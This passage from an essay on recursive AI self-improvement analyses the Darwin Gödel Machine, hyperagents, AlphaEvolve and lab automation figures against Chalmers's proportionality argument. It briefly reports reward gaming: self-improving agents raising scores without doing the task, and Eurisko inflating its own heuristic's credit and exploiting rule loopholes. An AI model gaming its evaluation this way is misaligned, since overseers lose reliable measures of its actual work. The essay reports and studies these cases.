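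In the main task, a program saw strings of ten bits, each labeled by whether the same unknown subset of bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. A few of the labels were wrong, and the program had to predict the labels of new strings.

Average scores rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 as the model, but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral, an open model. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5 had started slightly ahead, at 65% to GPT-4's 61%, mainly because GPT-4 wrote more complicated solutions that ran out of time. GPT-3.5 often produced reasonable ideas for a better improver but implemented them badly. One of its strategies, replacing bits of text at random, did little harm to a short solution but damaged the improver's longer code. Lenat had run into similar trouble when Eurisko edited long blocks of Lisp.

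So the same loop amplified itself with one model and got worse with another. This is consistent with Chalmers's definition, which makes self-amplification relative to a starting system. Whether programming ability is self-amplifying therefore depends on which system has it.

Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers that GPT-4 had produced and tried it on five new tasks.

| Task | Starting solution | After the original improver | After the improved one |
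|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a set of logical conditions (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network to cut the most links | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The hidden-rule task without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The improver got better at all five, though only slightly at the last. It had gained a better way to search. GPT-4 proposed methods such as keeping a list of the best solutions so far and working on several at once, or making bold changes early and cautious ones later. These methods are well known, so the loop seems to have brought out knowledge that GPT-4 already had. Zelikman and colleagues don't think the results were better than scaffolding written by experts, and don't count the system as fully recursive self-improvement, since GPT-4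 itself stays the same.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Goedel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change will help. It is very hard to prove in advance that a change, such as a new search tool, will make a coding agent better. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of how many programming tasks the changed agent could solve.

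Their first agent was deliberately simple. It had a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. Each round then produced one new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A language model goes through the logs of the parent's test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds this feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
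4. The child attempts ten programming tasks, and goes on to more if it does well enough.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The system tends to pick parents that have high scores and few children. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a later project with some of the same researchers, give a formula for a similar rule. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

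w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is its score, m is the average of the three best scores in the archive and n is its number of working children. Suppose m is 0.5. An agent that scores 0.5 and has three children gets a weight of 0.5 × 1/4, or 0.125. One that scores only 0.4 but has no children gets 0.27, so the system is about twice as likely to pick it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects, up from 20.0% at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The winning agent had scored 38.0% on the smaller sample of Polyglot tasks that guided the search. The difference is probably due to luck, which is likely to have helped the top scorer on a small sample. The SWE-bench figure may also be somewhat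 too high, because it comes from tasks used in the search.

The agents had learned to view and edit a few lines at a time instead of whole files. They also made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account, and had a model choose the best. These changes were sensible but not exotic, and the first agent was so basic that it left a lot of room for improvement.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. In one version, the first agent wrote every change, and better agents never took over. Scores rose early, but the gains soon tapered off. Another version kept no archive and built each change on the latest working agent, so one bad change made further improvement harder. In the full system, the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored lower than their parents.

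Comparison with the run that kept the first agent fixed showed that improved agents were better at designing agents than the original was. At least some of the gain in G therefore fed back into G′, the ability to create systems with G. Neural architecture search lacked this test, since Zoph and Le never reported rebuilding their controller from the better cell it had found.

The improvements also carried over to other models and other tasks.

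| Test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench with OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, for the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, for the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Switching to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no real difference to the first agent's score but added 9.5 points to the evolved agent's. Good scaffolding apparently lets an agent make use of a better model. The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one evolved there, but the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. An agent evolved only on Python tasks was about as good in other languages as one evolved on tasks in all of the languages.

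All of these tests involve programming, so they show that G was fairly broad, but not whether any other ability improved with it. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the best agent still trailed the leading commercial ones. Some self-improving agents have also raised their scores without doing the task, much as Eurisko's heuristic H59 gained credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

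### An agent's score and its descendants' scores

Zhang, Hu and colleagues assumed that an agent that solves more programming tasks is also better at rewriting itself. Chalmers's argument depends on a stronger version of this assumption, that G′ rises at least in proportion to G.

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) examined the family trees of agents from finished searches and compared each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants. They did this for the Darwin Gödel Machine and for SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent. In SICA, the best agent takes over the job of making improvements (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026).

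| What predicts the best descendant's score | Correlation on SWE-bench | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| The agent's own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| The combined results of the agent's family (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.778 | 0.626 |

This is about as direct a test of the proportionality thesis as anyone has run, though it measures programming ability rather than intelligence. An agent's own score is an estimate of its G, and its best descendant's score is an estimate of its G′. Squaring the correlations in the first two rows shows that an agent's own score accounts for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score. If the two always rose together, the correlations would be close to 1.

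There are several reasons not to read this as a refutation. The scores are noisy, which weakens any correlation. If an agent solves half of all tasks in the long run, its score will typically be off by six or seven percentage points on a sample of 60 tasks and by about 16 on a sample of ten. How well an agent's best descendant scores also depends on how often the search built on that agent. All the agents in a tree share one language model, so they may differ less in G′ than agents with different models would. The Self-Taught Optimizer's results with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 suggest that the model matters a great deal.

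Even so, the correlations are hard to reconcile with a thesis that is supposed to hold in every case. Among agents with the same model, being a better programmer seems to make an agent somewhat better at producing good programmers, but other things matter more. The ancestry of the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent also fits poorly with the thesis. Chalmers's derivation follows a chain in which every system has more G than the one before, and a search restricted to such chains would have missed that agent because some of its ancestors scored lower than their parents.

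Wang and colleagues used this finding to improve the search. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the combined test results of the agent and all its descendants. If an agent has passed 20 of 50 tests and its descendants have passed 60 of 100, its rating is 80/150, or 53%. The system also decides separately whether to create a new agent or test an existing one further, so it can drop an unpromising new agent after a few failures.

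All three systems started from the same agent and were allowed up to 800 task evaluations. The new system's best agent solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3%, and SICA's solved 50.0%, although repeated errors stopped SICA from modifying itself after 360 evaluations. The new system's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is only two tasks, which could easily be luck. The difference in computation is clearer: the new system used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, though part of the reduction came from running many agents in parallel.

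A longer run on the full set of 500 tasks shows how much the fixed model matters. Starting from a stronger agent and using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the search raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Most of the gain carried over to 207 related tasks the search had never used, where the evolved agent solved 40.1% and its ancestor 34.8%. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer than the evolved agent. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5 and changed nothing else, the evolved agent's score on these tasks rose to 47.8%. That 7.7-point gain was larger than the 5.3 points added by 8,000 evaluations of self-improvement.

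### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could rewrite their own code, but the model came up with each new feature by following a fixed set of instructions about coding, written by people. The system also depended on the task and the method of self-improvement both happening to be programming. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that if the task were writing poetry, an agent that wrote better poems wouldn't necessarily be better at changing its own code.

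A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which can edit both the task agent and itself. The language model, tasks and scoring remain fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

In coding, this extra freedom made little difference. On Polyglot, scores rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about the same gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The more interesting tests were outside coding. One task was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. Another was to write a reward function, the formula that scores behavior during training, for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk during the search, but in the final test it had to get its body as high as possible, which works best if it jumps.

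| System | Paper decisions | Robot task |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents with a meta agent that never changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The figures are medians of five runs. Hyperagents clearly beat the version whose meta agent never changed, which again suggests that letting the meta agent change helped. The difference between hyperagents and a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted was not statistically significant, so the loop did roughly as well as a person who rewrites the instructions for each new task.

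The first agent scored 0.0 on paper decisions, worse than a coin toss, because it didn't give its answers in the format the scoring program required. Part of the later gain came from fixing the format.

### What moved between domains

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether a meta agent that had improved on papers and robots would also be better at improving something else. The new task was to grade solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, using four grades. They froze meta agents from the earlier runs and gave each one 50 tries at producing a better grader. They measured the gain in accuracy from the starting grader to the best new one.

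| Taken from the earlier runs | Median gain after 50 tries |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| The task agent only | 0.100 |
| The meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which had never worked on mathematics. If H is the ability to grade proofs, then H′ is the ability to create systems that grade them, and H′ rose while the system was practicing other tasks. Chalmers argued that his conclusion follows as long as G tracks H′. This experiment measured whether the ability to make improvements spread to new tasks, while most of the earlier ones measured whether better performance did.

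The meta agents had built themselves tools that would help with almost any task. One recorded each version's score. Another stored notes, including one that a version had accepted 94% of papers, its accuracy had fallen to 52%, and the previous change had gone too far. Without such tools, a meta agent has little information about which changes have already failed.

However, the size of the gain is misleading. The starting grader scored zero because of the same formatting problem. Once that problem was fixed, even random guessing would get about a quarter of the grades right if they were equally common. The runs that used only the old task agent also varied widely, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.56 for their median gain.

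In a longer test, where the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached an accuracy of 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Experience on other tasks gave the agents a head start, but there's no good evidence that it let them get further. When one of the experienced meta agents began with a good human-designed grader instead of a broken one, it raised accuracy on the full set of problems from 56.1% to 60.1%. That gain is a better guide to what the method adds once the obvious faults are gone.

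Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Starting from random choice, the agents rediscovered standard methods for balancing promising candidates against untried ones. The median score across the paper and robotics tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-designed rule, but these differences weren't significant either.

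A run of 100 rounds on tasks involving papers and robots used about 83.6 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. About 33 million were used to rewrite the agents and the rest to test them. Using more tokens would not have helped for long, because improvement leveled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible, and say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. The fixed language model could also be responsible. To find out, one could restart one stalled run with a stronger model and another with new tasks, and see which began to improve again.

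### Later tests of the improvers

Researchers have since applied the idea to other parts of an agent. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) describes agents that revise written instructions for a task and, more slowly, the procedure they use to revise them. Live-SWE-agent changes its own tools while working on a problem. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places it in the same line of work as the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines.

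*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) measures the average quality of the agents that hyperagents produce, not just the quality of the best one. In a typical coding run, most self-modifications produced poor agents. The new agents solved an average of 17.0% of ten test tasks, and only one in 20 solved at least four. Adding a component that predicts the effect of a change before the agent makes it raised the average to 29.5% and the share of agents solving at least four tasks to 45%. Having the agents revise each draft once, without predictions, raised the average almost as much, to 29.25%. Combining the two gave 36.5%. People came up with both ideas, and both worked within 40 rounds. One might have expected hyperagents to find something as simple as checking their work if they had been very good at improving their own methods.

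*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence for recursive self-improvement, argues for separating how well an agent solves problems from how well it improves agents. One way is to give an earlier and a later improver the same starting point and compare what they produce. The review describes such a test for a system called AIDE², comparing an improver the system had discovered with one that people had designed. After three runs each, the discovered improver finished at 0.780 and the human-designed one at 0.782. The AIDE² researchers called the result inconclusive, which is fair, since three runs could have revealed only a large difference.

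## AI that improves the chips and code it runs on

The coding agents that rewrote themselves changed the program around a language model but not the model itself. A system can also affect the model indirectly, by improving the chips or software that a company uses to train it. Cheaper training lets the company train a larger model, or train for longer, on the same budget. The next model may then be better at everything, including subjects unrelated to chips.

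In Chalmers's terms, H can rise even when G is as narrow as arranging circuits, because extra computation helps with every ability of the next model. Unlike in the hide-and-seek tests, no skill has to transfer, so the correlation obstacle is much weaker here than in most of the earlier cases. It is less clear how much of the gain gets back to the system that produced it.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

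*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's method for laying out chips, later named AlphaChip. Each section of a chip contains some large components, mostly memory, and a huge number of tiny logic cells. AlphaChip's neural network places the large components one at a time, and conventional software then places the cells. A formula scores the layout by estimating wire length and crowding, and the network learns from the scores by reinforcement learning, as Zoph and Le's controller did. The network can also train on other chip sections first and apply what it learned to a new one.

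Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce chip layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers on power, performance and area. Google used it to design the TPUs that train its AI models.

Other researchers doubted that the learning had helped much. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) compared Google's public code with commercial software and with simulated annealing, a much older method that tries random changes and sometimes accepts a bad one to avoid getting stuck. The commercial software and simulated annealing both generally did better than Google's code. Igor Markov, a researcher at the chip-software company Synopsys, also argued that Google's original comparisons hadn't shown an advance. Li and Talwalkar made a similar complaint about neural architecture search, where a well-run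 random search did nearly as well as specialized search methods.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues hadn't run the method as published. They said Cheng's team had skipped the training on earlier chips, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many GPUs, stopped training too soon, and tested the method on chips unlike modern ones.

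The missing practice is a serious objection, since AlphaChip would improve with use by learning from earlier chips. But outsiders can't repeat Google's tests, because the TPU designs are secret. Google's continued use of AlphaChip shows that its engineers find the layouts good enough to manufacture. The self-improvement loop would depend on how much faster the chips are than they would have been with simulated annealing, and continued use doesn't establish that.

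### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can work on any problem whose solutions a computer can write as code and score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later account of its use in mathematics, describes two main parts: a language model that changes programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user. A search goes like this, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026):

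1. A person writes instructions for the task, a first program and an evaluator.
2. The system picks programs from its database, along with prompts from a separate pool.
3. Language models read these and propose changes to the code.
4. The system compiles each new program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. The best of the programs that work correctly go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

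The system can evolve several separate populations or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one, to avoid filling the database with near-copies of one program. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept an archive of weaker agents for a similar reason.

Defining the problem and how to score solutions is the first step, and it can be the hardest. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) follows experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical research. They spent many months working out which constraints they had failed to write down and what the evaluator should reward before the system reliably headed toward valid solutions. For code that only has to run faster, the evaluator is much simpler. It checks that the answers are still right and times the program.

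Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A kernel is a small program that repeatedly performs one type of calculation on a chip. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's changes, which speed up Gemini's training. The next Gemini can then run AlphaEvolve, so the loop is closed indirectly. The self-rewriting agents did not speed up the training of the models they ran on.

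### How a 23% gain becomes 1%

A kernel that runs 23% faster takes 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of the original time, so it saves 18.7%. If this shortened the whole training run by only 1%, the kernel must have accounted for about 1/18.7, or 5.3%, of the run. Reducing the kernel's time to zero would therefore have saved only about 5.3%.

The 1% saving lets the same computers do 1/0.99, or 1.0101, times as much work, a gain of 1.01%. Suppose Google uses all the extra computation to repeat the search that found the faster kernel, and that gains are proportional to the amount of searching, as in the compiler example. The second search, with 1.01% more computation, brings the total gain to 1.01% × 1.0101, or about 1.02%. The added gain is about a hundredth of the first, so k is about 0.01. Reinvesting forever would still leave the total at about 1.02%.

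Adding the data-center saving makes little difference. If all of the recovered 0.7% also went into the search, the first gain would be 1.7% and k would be about 0.017.

The assumption about proportional gains is probably too optimistic, since a search tends to find the easy improvements first. The assumption about where the saving goes may be too pessimistic, because Google is more likely to spend it on training a better Gemini, which might propose better changes. But for k to reach 1 that way, 1% more training would have to make Gemini good enough to find another saving of the same size that it would otherwise have missed, which I doubt.

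AlphaEvolve can also move on to other kernels. Ten separate savings of 1% would reduce training time to 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, of its original length, a cut of 9.6%. Each gain would be as large as the one before, so k would equal 1 by definition. But if engineers had simply pointed the system at ten different kernels, the tenth saving would depend almost not at all on the first nine, and the series would not be evidence of self-amplification.

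As with learned optimizers, a company can get the same benefit by buying more chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). One percent of that is about $2 billion, which is an excellent return on a search program, but a one percent gain adds only about two days of progress to a 200-day training run.

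### AlphaEvolve in 2026

In May, Google DeepMind (2026) published a longer list of AlphaEvolve's results. The system had helped design the next generation of TPUs, work that Dean, the company's chief scientist, described as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". It had also made Spanner, one of Google's databases, write 20% less data to storage per request, and had suggested ways to compile software that reduced the storage the software needed by nearly 9%.

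The chip work comes closest to a loop that could reinforce itself, since a better TPU speeds up everything that runs on it. The storage savings are useful to Google but help much less with training the next Gemini, because training is mostly arithmetic.

The largest gain was at a customer, the payments company Klarna, which used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Klarna's model doesn't propose AlphaEvolve's changes, so the loop is open and training the model faster doesn't improve the next search. The formula used for the kernel therefore means little here, though it would give k = 1, because a first gain of 100% would allow twice as much searching. Klarna's code may also have had more room for improvement than Google's, which specialists had been tuning for years.

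Google released AlphaEvolve to a limited group of cloud customers in December 2025 and to all cloud customers in July 2026 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria 2025, since updated). Other groups have built open-source versions, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. More users will probably speed up more programs, but most of the savings will go to companies that don't train the models used in the search.

### Whole laboratories

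AlphaEvolve handles one well-defined part of building an AI model. By late 2026 the leading laboratories were using AI agents for many other parts, and several had published figures. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the situation as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", as quoted by Scientific American.

Much of the published evidence concerns code. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Clark report that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily better code. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, their median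 guess was that AI had quadrupled their output, but the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Anthropic also gives each new Claude model the same small version of AlphaEvolve's job, which is to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This is a large gain in a narrow ability over several generations of model. The starting code was much easier to improve than the code Anthropic actually uses, so the result does not mean that Claude can be trained 52 times faster.

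Research that no one has broken into steps is a harder test. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a team of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, for example, reaching 70% would close half the gap.

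Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed all of their experiments themselves and closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents, because 800 hours is roughly ten times what two people work in a week. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. This last limitation matters most for a self-improvement loop, because a result has to work on the next large model before it can help build that model.

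Choosing what to study is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what they would have done. A second Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

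OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, and that the number of experiments per researcher was the highest on record. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI believes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but expects overall progress to lag behind these figures.

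The reason is Amdahl's law, which also explains why AlphaEvolve's 23% shrank to 1%. Speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part took. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time on a research project, and agents make it eight times faster. The project now takes 60% + 5% = 65% as long, so it goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

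A faster kernel speeds up only the kernel's share of the work, but agents may learn to do the other parts as well. If they learned to review code and choose experiments, the limit on the overall speedup would rise. Computation would remain a constraint, since even a perfect researcher has to wait for a training run to finish.

### Google's two accounts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, contains the most direct statement on whether all this has sped up progress. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but people had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed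 to more computation and investment in its organization.

The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to the speed of research. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share across Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%. If AI progress had sped up in proportion, the index would almost certainly have shown it.

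A month after the October report, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. He meant AI helping researchers design, train and debug the next models. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself.

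These statements can both be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI, so AI could be a major reason it stayed steady. A laboratory can also release models more often without improving them faster, by making several versions of one advance. The October report came out before three of the four models, so AI's contribution may have grown since.

The report and the interview still conflict somewhat, because Google had credited Argon's unusually good score to computation and investment, while Kavukcuoglu gave AI much of the credit for the same run of models. I put more weight on the report because it compares progress with an earlier trend, while the published accounts of the interview give no measurement. The report isn't disinterested either, since Google wrote it partly to show that its models were safe to release, and rapid self-improvement would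 have made that harder to show.

Outside researchers can't easily settle the matter. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that most of the available data comes from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much AI research is automated or the consequences of that automation. They propose that laboratories directly track its effects on AI progress and human oversight. Participants at a July 2025 workshop, described by Newman, Khan and colleagues in *When AI Builds AI*, had faced the same difficulty. Some observers saw AI's growing role in research as the start of rapid acceleration, while others saw it as an extension of the software tools that programmers have always used. Google's steady index fits the second view better so far, but it would also fit the early stages of the first.

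## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The published evidence ranges from one researcher's account of Eurisko to Google's index of a whole laboratory's progress, so ranking the eight cases by the size of their gains makes little sense. Comparing them on the five questions from the start is fairer.

| Case | What improved | Did it do the improving? | How the gains shrank | What transferred | What people supplied |
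|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Fleets, concepts and heuristics | Partly | Few strong heuristics; no record of the rate | A heuristic, to the next year's rules | Concepts for each field, regular reviews |
| Neural architecture search | Network designs | No | Little room left in the search space | Designs, to other image and text tasks | The search space and training methods |
| Learned optimizers | The rule for updating weights | Yes, in some experiments | Two attempts got worse or diverged; one sped up | Training skill, to larger networks | Tasks, outer loop, selection rule |
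| AlphaZero | Play at one game | Partly, by producing training games | Slower progress late in training | The method, to other problems | Rules, search method, network design |
| Simulated worlds | Agents' behavior | Partly, as opponents or teachers | Strategies ran out; later teaching helped less | Little from one game, more from many | Worlds, objects and possible goals |
| Self-set problems | A language model's answers | Yes, by setting the next problems | R-Zero's second gain was a tenth of its first | Code and games to mathematics | Base model and training algorithm |
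| Self-rewriting agents | The code around a model | Yes | Leveled off within a few hundred rounds | Coding gains to other models; the improver to a new field | Language model, tasks, scoring |
| Chips and training code | Speed and cost of computation | Indirectly | k of about 0.01 in a rough estimate | Cheaper computation, to any use | Problems, evaluators, most of the research |

How much a system contributed to its own improvement doesn't predict how much it improved. AlphaZero made enormous gains although it contributed only the games it trained on. The optimizers and coding agents helped make their successors much more directly but gained less.

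Letting the system influence its own evaluation caused problems both in Eurisko, where one heuristic inflated its own score, and in R-Zero, where the model's own answers served as labels. Most of the other loops relied on a score that the system couldn't change, such as the result of a game.

The entries on how the gains shrank are the least comparable. R-Zero's scores allow a direct estimate of k, while the figure for training code depends on assumptions about how Google would use the savings. For the other cases, the evidence is a flattening curve, a failed run or a researcher's impression.

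### Four explanations for the limits

The loops differ in whether their gains went beyond what their evaluators scored. Absolute Zero's checker scored only code, but its model improved more at mathematics. Architecture search scored designs on tiny photos and found some that also worked on large ones. Eurisko and KataGo seem to have improved only at what was scored. Eurisko found loopholes in a rulebook, and KataGo learned to beat copies of itself but not opponents who made it build a ring.

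How broadly a system's gains spread seems to depend more on the variety of tasks it is scored on than on their subject. Metz and colleagues trained optimizers on random subsets of roughly 6,000 tasks and tested them all on the same new tasks. The optimizers trained on more tasks did much better. Much of the XLand agents' breadth also came from the range of games they played. An evaluator that produces a single number can still reward broad ability if that number depends on enough different tasks.

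Architecture search may have leveled off because people had set the limits of the search space. This is a good explanation, since even random picks came close to the best designs. It also fits hide-and-seek, where a few boxes and ramps allowed a limited number of strategies. But the self-rewriting agents leveled off too, even though they worked in Python, which can express any program. Eurisko was also free to edit its own control code, but every attempt caused bugs.

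In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) show that an unlimited search space is of little use without a good way to search it. They used a tiny programming language that can express any computation. Among 164 million programs drawn at random, some produced arithmetic sequences, but none produced Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones. A model that was learning which programs to write found a geometric sequence by round 256 and the other three kinds by round 512. Random sampling would probably have taken more than 53,000 rounds to find each kind.

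*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cautions on theoretical grounds that proving a program's change to itself is an improvement doesn't prove that the program can now solve tasks its resources had put out of reach. For agents that can already write any program, the practical difficulty is finding a good one.

The slowdown could also occur because the improvements never change the system that makes them. This explanation fits architecture search and Klarna's faster training code completely, and AlphaZero in part, since better play never changed its search method. The optimizers are the main counterexample. Metz and colleagues compared their 2020 optimizer to a compiler that can compile itself, but neither that optimizer nor VeLO could keep improving a successor of the same design. The population of optimizers that trained each other did speed up, at least during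 the ten days that Metz and colleagues ran it.

Closing the loop may affect what spreads more than how long the gains last. On judging papers and training robots, hyperagents did only slightly better than a Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand. Zhang and colleagues then moved agents from both systems to grading mathematical proofs. After 50 tries at producing better agents for the new task, the median gain was 0.630 for the hyperagents and 0.0 for the other agents.

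The comparison is imperfect because fixed, human-written instructions still guided the Darwin Gödel Machine's search on the new task. Those instructions may explain its poor result, rather than anything its agents had failed to learn. The 0.630 also includes the gain from fixing the answer format.

The remaining explanation is that people did the hard steps. This fits Celo2 well, since changes made by hand produced most of its advantage over earlier optimizers. It also fits AlphaTensor, which needed people to turn matrix multiplication into a game. It fits AlphaZero and hyperagents less well, because nobody helped AlphaZero choose its moves during training, and hyperagents did about as well as people at adapting the instructions for new tasks.

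Eurisko is a mixed case. Lenat's slow work of splitting heuristics into small slots made the program usable, but Eurisko later did some splitting itself. When its descriptions of chips listed too many parts, it replaced the single parts slot with separate slots for gates, wires and other components. Lenat describes this kind of change as rare but important. Eurisko deserves only part of the credit for it, because it followed general heuristics about when to split a slot.

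People contributed something to every loop, so their involvement alone doesn't show that they did the hard part. A better test is to remove their contribution and see whether the gains stop. Lenat could have done this by running Eurisko without his reviews.

None of these explanations covers all eight cases. In every case, the loop improved one part of a process and left other parts fixed, though the fixed parts differed. AlphaZero couldn't change its search method, the optimizers couldn't make their gradient estimates less noisy, and the coding agents couldn't retrain their language model. This pattern is more a description than an explanation, unless someone can predict which fixed part will stop the gains.

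### Products, skills and methods

People can easily overstate how far a loop's gains transfer if they treat its product, the skill it trains and its method as the same thing. The product is something the loop makes, such as a fleet or a network design. The skill is an ability stored in a system's weights, such as AlphaZero's ability to play chess. The method is the procedure that produced the product or skill.

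The systems' products carried over to new tasks when those tasks were similar enough to the old ones. Cells found by architecture search worked on larger photos and in a translation system, but Eurisko's 1981 fleet was no longer useful after the rules changed.

Trained skills usually didn't transfer far. The AlphaZero papers didn't test whether learning one board game helped with another, but Soemers, Mella and colleagues did in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021). They used networks that accept boards of any size and a library of games that describes pieces and moves in a consistent format. This let them train a network on one game by self-play, match its inputs and outputs to those of another game, and copy the weights across. They then played the copied network against one trained directly on the new game.

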